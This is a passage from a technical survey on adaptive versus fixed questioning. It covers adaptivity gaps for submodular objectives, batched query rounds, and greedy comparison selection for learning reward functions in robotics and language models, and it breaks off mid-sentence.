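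A looser definition of a fixed questionnaire sets only the order of the questions and lets the learner stop once the ideal is known. The best fixed order then takes 4.4 questions on average for eight options and about 512 for 1,024. Golovin and Krause proved that no fixed order can do much better in such problems. After a quarter of the questions, any fixed order has at most an even chance of having found the answer. The gap between fixed and adaptive questioning therefore grows like n/log n, even though the objective is adaptive submodular.

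The fixed-budget gap in the same row is small. With three questions, the tree rules out only about 1.17 times as much probability as the best questionnaire. Even in a very long row, no budget raises the ratio above about 1.17, because k evenly spaced questions leave only 1/(k + 1) of the probability on average. Fixed questions quickly remove most of the probability, but they are very slow to separate the last few candidates.

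### Independent items

The fixed-budget gap is also small when the items' outcomes are independent, as with sensors that fail independently. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, proved that for monotone submodular objectives the gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, and that no smaller constant is possible. They had announced the result with Amin Saberi in 2008. The bound holds for a limit of k items and, more generally, for *matroid* constraints, such as a separate limit for each type of item.

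This example comes close to the limit. A building has 100 rooms, each sensor works with probability 1%, and the budget is 10,000 sensors. The best fixed plan puts 100 sensors in each room and covers about 63 rooms on average. An adaptive installer adds sensors to a room until one works, then moves to the next, and covers about 96 rooms.

The best fixed set achieves at least 63% of the best adaptive value. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh give an efficient algorithm that finds a fixed set with nearly this guarantee. The greedy adaptive policy has the same 63% guarantee when limited to k items, so seeing the answers barely improves the worst-case guarantee that an efficient algorithm can achieve.

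*Submodular Dominance and Applications* (2022) extends the factor of 1.58 to some constraints beyond matroids. *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla, 2016) allows any *prefix-closed* constraint, meaning that any initial part of an allowed sequence of queries is also allowed. Examples include a limit on how far a robot can travel and a required order for tests. The paper proves that the gap is at most 3, and *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (Bradac, Singla and Zuzic, 2019) shows that the exact limit is 2.

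| Submodular objective, independent items | Constraint | Largest fixed-budget gap |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | k items, or any matroid | e/(e − 1), about 1.58 (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh) |
| Monotone | Any prefix-closed constraint | exactly 2 (Bradac and colleagues) |
| Not monotone, harmful items can be discarded | Any prefix-closed constraint | at most 40 (Gupta and colleagues) |

The result in the last row depends on being allowed to discard chosen items at the end. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that the gap for non-monotone objectives can be arbitrarily large if every chosen item counts.

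The constants also depend on diminishing returns. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, there are 100 types of item with 100 copies each, every copy works with probability 1/2, and the value is 1 only if the learner finds a working copy of every type. With 400 tries, the best fixed plan tests four copies of each type and succeeds 0.16% of the time. An adaptive learner moves on to the next type as soon as a copy works, needs about 200 tries on average, and almost always succeeds. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) gives a less artificial objective, the total value of the items the learner keeps, with restrictions on which items it may test and which it may keep together. With n independent items, the gap can grow on the order of (log n/log log n)².

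### A random path through the adaptive tree

Gupta and colleagues bound the gap by turning the best adaptive tree into a fixed plan. They imagine an outcome for each item, follow the tree from root to leaf according to these outcomes, and list every item on the path. The learner then tests exactly those items, whose real outcomes may differ from the imagined ones.

Bradac and colleagues prove that this list achieves at least half the tree's value on average. Let I be the imagined outcome of the first item and R its real outcome. Suppose that someone following the tree received both outcomes at every step. This can only help, and by submodularity the first item then adds at most f(I) + f(R). Since I and R have the same distribution, that is 2 · f(R) on average. So

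- tree ≤ average of [2 · f(R) + value of the tree's next branch, with I and R already collected];
- list ≥ average of [f(R) + value of the list from that branch, with I and R already collected].

The second line leaves the value of I out of the list's total but treats I as already collected, which can only lower the value of later items. Both lines then leave the same problem on a shorter tree. If the list achieves at least half the value on the shorter tree, it also does so on the whole tree, and the result follows by induction.

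In the building with 100 rooms, this list covers only about 48 rooms, almost exactly half of what the adaptive installer covers. The best fixed plan covers 63, so the method can miss good plans. Under other constraints, however, there may be no fixed plan that achieves more than half of what an adaptive one does. Bradac and colleagues show this with a lottery example. Tickets come in columns, each ticket wins with a small probability ε, and each column pays out only once. Every ticket the player opens shrinks the prizes in all later columns by a factor of 1 − ε, and the player cannot go back. If the first prize is 1, a player who leaves a column as soon as a ticket wins earns 2 − ε on average, while a player who has to decide beforehand how long to stay in each column earns at most 1 on average.

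### When one unknown determines the answers

The random-path proof fails for identification because it requires the outcomes of different items to be independent. When a single hidden ideal determines every answer, questions chosen for an imagined person may be useless for the real one. In the row of eight, an imagined ideal of 6 produces the list "4 or 5?", "6 or 7?" and "5 or 6?". If the real ideal is 2, the answer to "4 or 5?" makes the other two answers certain. Any list made this way identifies only two of the eight ideals.

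Adaptive questioning does not always help when answers are dependent. In Gaussian linear regression, for example, the answers never change which question is best next. Golovin and Krause had no lower bound on the fixed-budget gap for adaptive submodular objectives in general, but Esfandiari and colleagues later showed that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

In a small version of their example, 1,023 items lie in ten bags of sizes 1, 2, 4, ..., 512, and the learner does not know which items share a bag. Choosing an item reveals everything else in its bag, and the value is the number of bags reached. This objective is adaptive submodular because an item adds 1 until the learner has reached its bag and 0 afterwards. An adaptive learner reaches all ten bags with ten choices. Ten items chosen in advance reach only about 3.7 bags on average, because most of them come from the few largest bags.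 With 100 bags and 100 choices, a fixed list reaches about seven.

### Reaching a target in a few rounds

A fixed plan can need far more items than an adaptive one to reach a given target, even when the items are independent. Suppose one large sensor covers 99 of 100 rooms, missing one at random, and 100 small sensors each reliably cover a different room. To cover every room, an adaptive installer uses the large sensor, sees which room is missing, and adds the small sensor for that room, using two sensors. An installer who follows a fixed order needs 51.5 on average. With a budget of two sensors, however, the fixed plan covers 99.01 rooms on average and the adaptive plan covers 100.

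Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna (2018), in *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity*, asked how much of this loss a few rounds of adaptivity would remove. In each round the learner fixes an order for all remaining items, works through it up to some stopping point, and then uses the results to choose a new order. For independent items and a whole-number target Q, they proved that r rounds are enough to reach the target with an expected number of items at most about Q^(1/r) times the fully adaptive optimum, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that for a fixed number of rounds, no algorithm can improve on the Q^(1/r) growth rate in the worst case.

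Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021), in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, extended the trade-off to dependent answers, which includes identification. With s hypotheses, their algorithm costs at most on the order of

r · s^(1/r) · log s

times as much as the best adaptive policy. At the start of each round, it ranks the remaining tests by expected progress per unit of cost, averaged over the answers that tests higher up the list might receive. The learner works down the list until the number of remaining hypotheses has fallen by a factor of s^(1/r). With 1,000 hypotheses and three rounds, the number falls to about 100, then to about 10, then to one.

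The dependence on s^(1/r) is unavoidable too. In one of the paper's examples, a prize is behind one of about a trillion doors. Twenty yes-or-no questions identify which of a million corridors it is in, and each corridor has its own 20 questions that identify the door. With three rounds, a learner can find the prize in 41 queries. With only two, the learner has to choose questions for a corridor before knowing which corridor the prize is in, or open doors before knowing which door to try. This provably takes at least 16,384 queries on average.

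### Deciding when to send a batch

Esfandiari and colleagues let the size of each batch depend on how much the missing answers matter. Before adding a question, the learner calculates the best expected gain that any question offers without the answers to those already in the batch. It then calculates what the best gain would be on average if those answers were known first. The ratio of the first value to the second is the *information gap*. The learner adds questions while this ratio is at least 1 − ε, then sends the batch.

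In the row of eight, the learner starts with "4 or 5?". The best next question removes an expected 0.125 of the probability if it is chosen before the answer arrives, and 0.25 if it is chosen after. The ratio is 1/2, so for any ε below 1/2 the learner sends "4 or 5?" by itself. In the building with 100 unreliable sensors per room, early results hardly affect where the next sensor should go, and with ε = 0.1 the first batch contains 1,100 sensors.

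For adaptive submodular objectives with n queries available and a budget of k, this rule achieves nearly 63% of the best fully adaptive value within order log n · log k rounds. The example with the bags shows that guaranteeing any constant fraction of that value takes at least order log n rounds in the worst case. It also shows that fixed batches of r queries can guarantee at most a fraction of order log²(r)/r. For a fixed target Q, a similar rule keeps the logarithmic cost bound that Esfandiari and colleagues proved for the fully adaptive greedy policy. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, it finishes within order log n · log(nQ/η) rounds, where η is again the smallest possible shortfall.

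### A survey in several mailings

A researcher who sends out a survey in batches can often get most of the benefit of adaptivity from two or three mailings. In a row of options, the best plan divides the remaining options into nearly equal groups each time:

| Mailings | Most questions needed, 8 options | Most questions needed, 1,024 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 4 | 62 |
| 3 | 3 | 28 |
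| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 |

Adding a second mailing saves by far the most questions. With 1,024 options, for instance, 31 questions are enough to find the right group of 32, and 31 more are enough to find the ideal option within it. This assumes error-free answers and a separate second questionnaire for each group of people. The same trade-off arises when a program requests comparisons in batches to learn a reward function.

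Experiments by Ghuge and colleagues also suggest that a few rounds are enough. The experiments used the database of toxins and symptoms on which Al-Thani and colleagues later tested the greedy policy. When all tests cost the same, three rounds brought the average number of tests very close to log₂(s), the minimum for any policy. On random problems with 10,000 hypotheses and 100 tests, using more than about six rounds did not lower the cost further.

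But in these experiments the learner saw each answer within a round and could stop partway down the list, whereas the answers to a mailing all come back together. Agarwal and colleagues point out that when answers arrive together and items are independent, a plan that must never miss the target generally has to include every remaining item in its last batch. Ghuge and colleagues therefore accept a small probability of failure. Keeping the same number of rounds multiplies their cost bound by the number of rounds divided by that probability, which is 30 for three rounds and a 10% chance of failure. Roughly doubling the number of rounds avoids most of this increase, and the chance of failure then falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

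Other recent work studies partly adaptive plans for packing a knapsack with items of uncertain size. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, study the case where overfilling the knapsack forfeits everything. They bound how much a constant number of adaptive queries gains over none, and how close it comes to full adaptivity. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (2025) subtracts the items' costs from their value, which makes the adaptivity gap unbounded and dependent on α, a measure of the return on investment. A fixed batch loses a factor of order α, and a plan that adapts only when to stop loses a factor of order √α. A plan that can also skip items loses only a constant factor.

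Skipping works well in surveys too, because it needs only one mailing. A printed questionnaire for the row of eight could list "4 or 5?", "2 or 3?" and "6 or 7?" first and the other four questions after them, with instructions to skip any question that earlier answers have settled. Each person would then answer exactly the three questions on their path through the adaptive tree.

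## Greedy comparisons for learning reward functions, 2017 onwards

A *reward function* scores each way of doing a task, and a robot then looks for behaviour with a high score. Such functions are hard to write down, and demonstrating the behaviour can be just as hard. Few people can steer a robot arm with seven joints, and some would want a car to drive differently from the way they do. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead learned the reward function from comparisons and chose each comparison greedily.

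### Volume removal

The person compares two *trajectories*, which are short sequences of states and actions, such as two ways for a car to pass another from the same starting position. The reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features,

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ),

where Φ(ξ) lists the features and w the unknown weights. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, used five features for driving: distance from the road's edges, keeping to a lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. The person's choices follow the logistic model.

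The learner starts with a uniform prior over all weight vectors of length at most 1. After each answer, it multiplies the density at each weight vector by the probability that a person with those weights would give that answer. It does not rescale the result to add up to 1, and the remaining total is called the *volume*. *Volume removal* picks the comparison expected to reduce the volume the most.

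If volumes a and b would remain after the two possible answers, the expected reduction is 2ab/(a + b). This is the same harmonic mean as for error-free questions, and the same argument shows that the volume removed is adaptive submodular. Sadigh could therefore apply the fixed-budget theorem of Golovin and Krause (2011). If the greedy learner asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive policy, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. For example, 2.3 times as many questions are enough to remove at least 90% as much volume.

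The theorem does not account for two sources of error that Sadigh acknowledges. The learner represents the density by a sample of weight vectors, and its search may not find the best pair of trajectories. In simulated driving, volume removal still approached the true reward faster than methods that did not choose questions actively or did not construct new trajectories for them.

### The best question can teach nothing

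Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a more basic problem. Let P(q) be the average chance of answer q over all the weights the learner considers possible. Answer q arrives with probability P(q) and leaves a fraction P(q) of the volume, so the expected fraction removed is

1 − Σ P(q)².

The answers' probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. With K options, no question can remove more than 1 − 1/K on average. If all K options are the same trajectory, each has a 1/K chance of being picked whatever the person's weights w, so the question removes the maximum but leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged.

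The guarantee still holds for a learner that only asks the person to compare identical trajectories, even though the answers teach it nothing about the person. Ten such questions remove 99.9% of the volume, and no policy with ten two-way questions can remove more on average, so the learner is exactly optimal by this measure.

The missing rescaling causes this. In terms of Golovin, Krause and Ray's noise patterns, volume removal is GBS with a copy of each weight vector for every pattern of errors. An answer to a meaningless question rules out half the copies of every weight vector. Volume removal counts this as progress, even though the vectors' relative probabilities don't change. Plain edge discounting favours coin flips for the same reason.

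*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) still credits volume removal with theoretical guarantees, which can mislead because the guarantees apply only to the volume removed. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the longer version of Bıyık and colleagues' work, acknowledges that the result reveals little about learning performance.

Bıyık and colleagues suggest that volume removal worked in earlier experiments because the search for the best question often stopped at a local optimum, which can be more informative than the global one. It may also have helped that Sadigh's algorithm sped up sampling by replacing the logistic probability with min(1, e^x), where x is the reward difference in favour of the chosen option. When the two trajectories are identical, x is 0, so this shortcut multiplies every density by 1 and removes no volume. The theorem,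 however, assumes the logistic form.

### Questions a person can answer

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy due to noise. The first term favours questions whose answers the learner cannot predict, and the second penalizes questions the person cannot answer confidently.

One of their examples is a robot that has to learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Suppose that every ideal speed in this range is equally likely, and that utility falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the ideal:

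| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 5? | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1? | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| 2.5 or 7.5? | 0.500 | 0.74 |
| 2 or 7? | 0.495 | 0.73 |

Volume removal cannot tell the first three questions apart, and it ranks the useful fourth question below the meaningless first one.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions and let the learner choose from 500,000 randomly generated questions. With information gain, the learner's estimates approached the true weights faster on all four tasks, and the simulated users made fewer wrong choices. These users answered according to the model that the learner assumed, which real people may not do.

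The advantage remained when users could also answer "about equal". With this option, identical trajectories are no longer the best question for volume removal, but they can still score higher than an informative comparison. With the settings in the experiments, a person shown two identical trajectories answers "about equal" 46% of the time, and the question removes 0.64 of the volume on average. A comparison in which every possible user has a clear favourite, with half favouring each option, removes only 0.50.

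In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end, they saw the best trajectory under each learned reward in the two simulations and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

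So the case for information gain is good on the evidence of these experiments. The theorem that came with it is another matter.

### A guarantee against fixed questionnaires only

Bıyık and colleagues claimed that greedy information gain has the same kind of guarantee as volume removal. With ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the optimal sequence, it would gain at least 1 − ε times as much information. In their proof, they note that mutual information is monotone and submodular, then cite the 1978 theorem about sets. But that theorem applies to sets chosen in advance, and submodularity of a set's average gain does not imply adaptive submodularity.

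Suppose two candidate rewards have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and several questions separate them. Each answer is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. The first answer gives an expected 0.21 bits of information. If it favours the unlikely reward, which happens 18% of the time, the two candidates become equally probable and the next answer gives an expected 0.53 bits. If it favours the likely reward, the next answer gives only 0.03 bits on average.

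The second answer provides 0.12 bits on average, less than the first, so the information from a fixed set of queries has diminishing returns. But information gain is not adaptive submodular, because the gain more than doubles after a surprising answer. The 2020 version corrects the claim, stating that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular and so has no theoretical guarantees.

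That correction withdraws slightly more than necessary. The greedy learner, which adapts to the answers, still gains at least 63% of the information that the best *fixed* set of questions of the same size would provide. The argument requires that the answers are independent once the weights are known, the list of possible questions is finite, and the learner computes the gains exactly.

Let S be the best fixed set of k questions. Because the errors in their answers are independent, the questions in S can together add no more information than the sum of their separate gains, whatever answers the greedy learner has already received. So at least one of them adds at least 1/k of what all of S would add, and the greedy question gains at least as much. The information already collected, plus what S would still add, is on average at least the information in S alone. Each greedy question therefore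 closes at least 1/k of the expected gap to S. By the usual calculation, the learner's expected information is at least 63% of that in S after k questions, and at least a fraction 1 − ε of it after k · ln(1/ε).

This can be a weak standard. In an error-free row of 1,024 equally likely options, ten adaptive questions yield 10 bits, while the best ten fixed questions yield about 3.5. The theorem then promises the greedy learner only about 2.2 bits, although it actually gets all 10. (The guarantee for greedy information gain against adaptive policies, under a separability condition on the noise, is a separate result with a different proof.)

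The same gap affects the stopping rule in both versions of the paper. Each question has a cost in bits, and the learner is supposed to stop exactly when no single question is expected to gain more than it costs. The proof again assumes that questions cannot become more valuable later.

With the two candidate rewards above and a cost of 0.22 bits per question, the rule stops at once, since the first answer provides only 0.21 bits on average. But a learner could ask one question and continue only if the answer is surprising. The first question loses 0.01 bits on average. A surprising answer occurs 18% of the time, and the second question then has a net value of 0.31 bits, which adds 0.06 on average. The plan gains about 0.05 bits overall, so stopping at once is not optimal. The rule may still be useful in practice, since in simulations it ended questioning close to the point where total information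 minus cost was highest.

### Choosing comparisons in batches

Constructing a good pair of trajectories to compare is slow. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) reports that computing one question took 79 to 189 seconds, depending on the task. Choosing ten questions at a time from a ready-made list cut this to about 4 to 6 seconds per question, and people with similar preferences could answer the questions in a batch at the same time.

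The simplest method takes the ten questions with the highest individual scores, but these are often nearly the same. Bıyık and Sadigh's best method, *successive elimination*, starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions. It finds the two most similar ones, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

They proved that, given b · ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive policy, both methods remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume, where b is the batch size. The proof uses the fact that the highest-scoring question always stays in the batch, and assumes that the other b − 1 remove no volume. With batches of ten, the learner may therefore need 23 times as many questions as the best policy to guarantee removing 90% as much volume. The bound still concerns only volume, and it is the same whether the other nine questions are varied or nearly identical, so it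 cannot explain why successive elimination works better.

Later work used a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution over sets that favours varied ones. For two questions with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the preference for choosing both is proportional to

q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²).

Two nearly identical questions with scores of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 have a determinant of 0.19. Two questions with lower scores of 0.8 but a similarity of only 0.1 have a determinant of 0.41, so the method prefers the second pair. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) still scored questions by volume removal. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) switched to information gain.

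The 2024 paper gives a guarantee for finding the most probable batch under this distribution. One algorithm comes within a factor of e^k for a batch of k questions, which is about 22,000 for ten questions. The faster greedy method used in the experiments has a weaker guarantee. More importantly, both guarantees apply to the determinant, and even the most probable batch need not be the most informative about the reward.

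A guarantee for fixed sets does apply here, because the answers to a batch arrive together. Under the three conditions above, the batch's joint information gain is submodular. A learner who adds questions one at a time, each for its gain *in combination with* those already in the batch, therefore gets at least 63% of the information of the best batch. This takes a lot of computation, since ten two-way questions have 1,024 combinations of answers. The heuristics avoid this by scoring each question separately and using similarity to account for overlap.

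In simulations with 100 random reward functions per task and simulated users who made no errors, the determinantal method learned fastest on four of five tasks, and successive elimination was best on the fifth. Batch questions took about three to four seconds each, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for questions constructed one by one.

These experiments don't cleanly measure how much batching loses. On two tasks, the one-by-one learner did poorly because its search over continuous trajectories failed, which the batch learner avoided by using a list. On the simple control problem in the 2018 paper, where the search worked, choosing questions one by one did better per question than every batch method.

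Bıyık and Sadigh also tried successive elimination with ten people, who each answered 150 questions per task. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. The researchers judged this from the resulting behaviour and had no comparison group answering questions chosen another way.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out that volume removal and information gain both target uncertainty about the reward's parameters, but a robot's user mostly cares about what the robot does.

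Suppose a car has two routes, and the fast one is better than the comfortable one exactly when the weight on speed is above 0.7. The weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and error-free comparisons can test any threshold. Asking whether the weight is above 0.7 settles the choice of route in one question. Greedy information gain selects 0.5 as the first threshold instead, because testing it gains 1 bit rather than 0.88. It then keeps halving the range, and needs two questions on average before the route is certain. Narrowing the weight to within 0.01 this way takes about seven questions.

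Other differences between rewards never affect the best behaviour. Let c be any function of the state, and add c(s) − γ · c(s′) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts each later step. Over T steps the discounted additions cancel except for the two ends:

c(s₀) − γ^T · c(s_T).

If the task continues indefinitely and γ is below 1, the second term vanishes for bounded c. Every policy then gains the same amount, c(s₀), so their ranking doesn't change. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this fact to estimate differences in value between policies from observed behaviour, without knowing which of the equivalent rewards is the true one. But a comparison of two short trajectories that end in different states still depends on c, so a learner can ask questions about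 c that don't help it rank policies.

Information gain assigns no value to distinguishing two sets of weights that predict the same answer probabilities for every available comparison. Queries are wasted on distinguishing rewards that predict different answers but lead to the same action.

One response is to choose questions by *regret*, the reward that the robot would lose by acting on the wrong weights. The learner looks for two plausible sets of weights that would lose a lot of reward if confused, and shows the person the best trajectory for each. In the example with two routes, weights of 0.2 and 0.6 both favour the comfortable route, so confusing them loses no reward and the learner has no reason to separate them. According to *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for reward learning, rules based on regret or on sampling plausible rewards need less data when the goal is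 to find the best trajectory rather than the reward itself. The drawback is that the learner must be able to compute the best behaviour for any candidate reward, which can be very slow for a complex robot.

Another response, used in *A Generalized Acquisition Function*, is to group rewards that lead to the same behaviour and seek information only about the group. These groups are equivalence classes in the terms of EC². But answers that are independent given the exact weights may be dependent given only the group, and then even the 63% guarantee against fixed questionnaires can fail, as it does in the example with the swapped buttons. EC² and ECED have guarantees for finding a class, under their own assumptions about noise.

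Which rewards are equivalent also depends on where the robot will be used. The cancellation above holds only if the discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same, as the 2025 paper on inverse reinforcement learning stresses. Observed behaviour leaves even more rewards possible. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that rewards consistent with one observed policy can take arbitrary values in states the policy never visits.

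*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports a study with 15 people in which some robots that had learned only from demonstrations put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. When the researchers moved the obstacle closer to them, these robots did not try to reach their goal. A learner that stops asking questions once the behaviour is settled in one environment could make the same mistake in another, so some questions that look wasteful may be worth asking if the robot will be used elsewhere.

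Recent work has kept the greedy rule and extended it to larger models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses information gain to choose comparisons for neural networks, which can represent rewards that no weighted sum of hand-picked features can. Computing this gain is difficult because it requires a sample of plausible networks after each answer. The paper's method, PreferenceEKF, makes that sampling feasible for networks with many parameters. It still selects comparisons for information about the parameters, so it leaves open which differences between rewards matter for behaviour.

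## When people's answers do not fit the model

If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the three-question search over eight options keeps the true ideal only 73% of the time (0.9³), because a single wrong answer eliminates it permanently. A learner that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule never eliminates an option, so further questions can correct an early mistake. After the same three answers, it gives the leading option a probability between 63% and 88%, depending on which option leads.

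But Bayesian updating needs a model of the person who answers. Most theorems about noisy answers share four assumptions: one of the hypotheses is true, the learner knows how often answers are wrong, answers are independent given the hypothesis, and asking a question does not change the preference. (EC² allows related errors, but the learner must then know the probability of every error pattern.)

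### The wrong noise rate

Suppose that two equally likely ideals remain, and the learner asks questions that separate them until it is at least 95% sure. With a constant error rate, all that matters is the lead, meaning the number of answers for one ideal minus the number for the other. A learner who assumes 10% errors stops at a lead of two, and one who assumes 30% stops at a lead of four:

| True error rate | Assumed error rate | Average questions | Learner's confidence | Actually right |
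|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.4 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 5.0 | 96.7% | 99.98% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.4 | 98.8% | 84.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 9.3 | 96.7% | 96.7% |

Assuming too much noise wastes questions. Assuming too little is worse, because the learner stops early and reports a confidence it hasn't earned.

Zhao and Jun's algorithm with a proven bound has this problem too. Setting the length of its warm-up stage requires knowing beforehand how predictable the most lopsided comparison is.

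The learner can instead estimate the noise along with the preference. Bıyık and colleagues describe two ways to do so. The first scores questions only by how much they reveal about the reward weights, averaged over possible noise parameters. The second scores them by how much they reveal about the weights and the noise parameters together. It takes much less computation, but the learner may use some questions to learn only about the noise.

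Choosing questions for information about both the weights and the noise level takes less computation and also fits the theory better. An unknown noise level affects every answer, so, as with the swapped buttons, the answers are independent given the weights and the noise level together but not given the weights alone. The 63% guarantee relative to fixed questionnaires therefore still applies to information about both, but not to information about the weights alone.

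### When no hypothesis is true

More answers do not help if the person's preference is missing from the learner's list of possibilities. Suppose someone likes option 7 best in the row of eight but has a second, lower peak at option 2, and prefers 4 to 5. They answer "4" to "4 or 5?", then "2" to "2 or 3?" and "2" to "1 or 2?". All three answers are accurate, yet the learner settles on option 2. If it assumes single-peaked preferences and a 10% error rate, and receives each answer three times, it assigns option 2 a probability of 99.6%.

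In one study, ten people each answered 150 questions per task. Biyik and colleagues report that one participant mistook some collisions in the driving simulation for near misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of speed. The learner's features recorded the distance between the cars but could not represent what this person believed they saw. The learned weights were less certain for this person and for another who preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road.

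In the tossing task, people could aim at either of two baskets, but none of the four features distinguishes them. The model can therefore represent a preference for the far basket only as a preference for long throws. Some participants rated a throw that overshot the far basket higher than one that landed in the near basket, because the long throw was at least an attempt at the far one, so using throw length as a substitute may have worked for them. It would fail for someone who wanted the far basket but disliked overshooting it.

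### Nearly equal options and "about equal"

A constant error rate is itself a poor model when some pairs of options are much more alike than others. In the robot speed example, someone choosing between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second picks the better one at most 55% of the time. A learner that assumes a 10% error rate multiplies the odds by 9 after the answer, when it should multiply them by at most about 1.2.

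The logistic model builds this in, but it still forces a choice. Bıyık and colleagues added an "about equal" answer with a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person can notice. For options with rewards R₁ and R₂,

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + R₂ − R₁)),

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(first) · P(second),

with P(second) defined in the same way as P(first). If δ is 0, this is the ordinary logistic model.

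With δ = 1 and a reward difference of 1, the person picks the better option 50% of the time, the worse one 12% of the time, and says "about equal" otherwise. Without the third answer, they would pick the worse one 27% of the time. If the goal is only to learn which option is better, and each is equally likely to be better beforehand, adding "about equal" raises the information gain from 0.16 to 0.18 bits. "About equal" carries no information in that case, so the improvement comes from the other two answers, which are more reliable when the third is available.

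In simulations, the "about equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. To find out why, Bıyık and colleagues also ran a version that discarded every "about equal" response. Learning slowed in the driving, tossing and robot-arm tasks, which shows that those responses were informative, but it barely changed in the abstract control problem. They also tested 100 simulated users, each with a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 2. Giving the learner the threshold helped, but even without it, the learner did better with the option than without the option.

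These users were all simulated, with answers drawn from the same model. The studies with 15 and 12 real people required them to choose one of the two trajectories. People might say "about equal" to avoid a hard decision or to finish sooner, and these results don't show how that would affect learning.

### Biases and earlier questions

Independence fails whenever something about the person affects several answers. Suppose someone favours whichever option appears first, as if it were worth an extra 0.5. With a true difference of 1, they choose correctly 82% of the time if the better option comes first and 62% of the time if it comes second. When two options are identical, they still pick the first 62% of the time, so repeating the question in the same order increases the learner's estimated probability of a preference that doesn't exist. Randomizing the order fixes most of this and gives an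 average accuracy of 72%, almost the 73% of the unbiased model.

Questions that alter the answers to later ones are harder to deal with. In experiments published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky had people choose between pairs of products in which extra quality was either expensive or cheap, and then gave everyone the same new pair. People who had first seen pairs in which extra quality was expensive were more likely to pay for it in the new pair, presumably because it now looked like a bargain.

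This undermines the proof of the 63% theorem, which assumes that the person would answer the best policy's questions the same way with or without the greedy ones. Unlike a printed questionnaire, an adaptive learner also asks different people different questions, so two people with the same preferences could get different results because one early error led to a different series of comparisons.

The robot studies did not measure such effects. Participants first ranked plain-language descriptions of the features, a step meant to encourage consistent answers. That is sensible for comparing two ways of choosing questions, but it also makes people's answers fit the model better than they might at home.

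### Questions that have to be generated

The proofs also assume a fixed, finite list of questions, which the learner searches exactly. A robot has to construct its questions. For the robot arm in Biyik and colleagues' simulations, a question is a pair of trajectories, each with 19 time steps and seven control values per step, so the search covers 266 numbers plus the starting state. The search could not produce questions in a reasonable time. In the 15-person study reported in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several participants complained about the wait.

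The usual remedy is a pool of 500,000 pairs made from random actions. The pool need not contain any good behaviour, since comparisons between bad trajectories can also reveal the weights if they cover the features well. A pool of that size has a 99.3% chance of including at least one of the best 0.001% of all random pairs. But if the really informative pairs are rarer than that, as they may be when only skilled behaviour reveals some preference, even a pair in the top 0.001% could be much less informative than the best possible one. Golovin and Krause's theorem for approximate search would cover this loss if a bound on it were known, but it usually isn't.

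With language models, the pool of questions also changes. In *online* training, the model generates several responses to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and the model is trained on the results, which changes the responses it generates next. The available questions therefore depend on earlier answers, and the "best policy for this list" in the theorems has no clear counterpart.

### Log-determinant designs for language models

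Most of the theory for language models comes from the statistics of experimental design. Let x be the difference between the features of two responses, usually taken from the last layer of a neural network, and assume a linear reward with logistic noise. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) · xxᵀ to an *information matrix* V, where p is the probability that the first response wins. A *D-optimal* design makes the determinant of V as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible reward weights as small as possible. The greedy rule picks the comparison with the largest increase in log det V, which is

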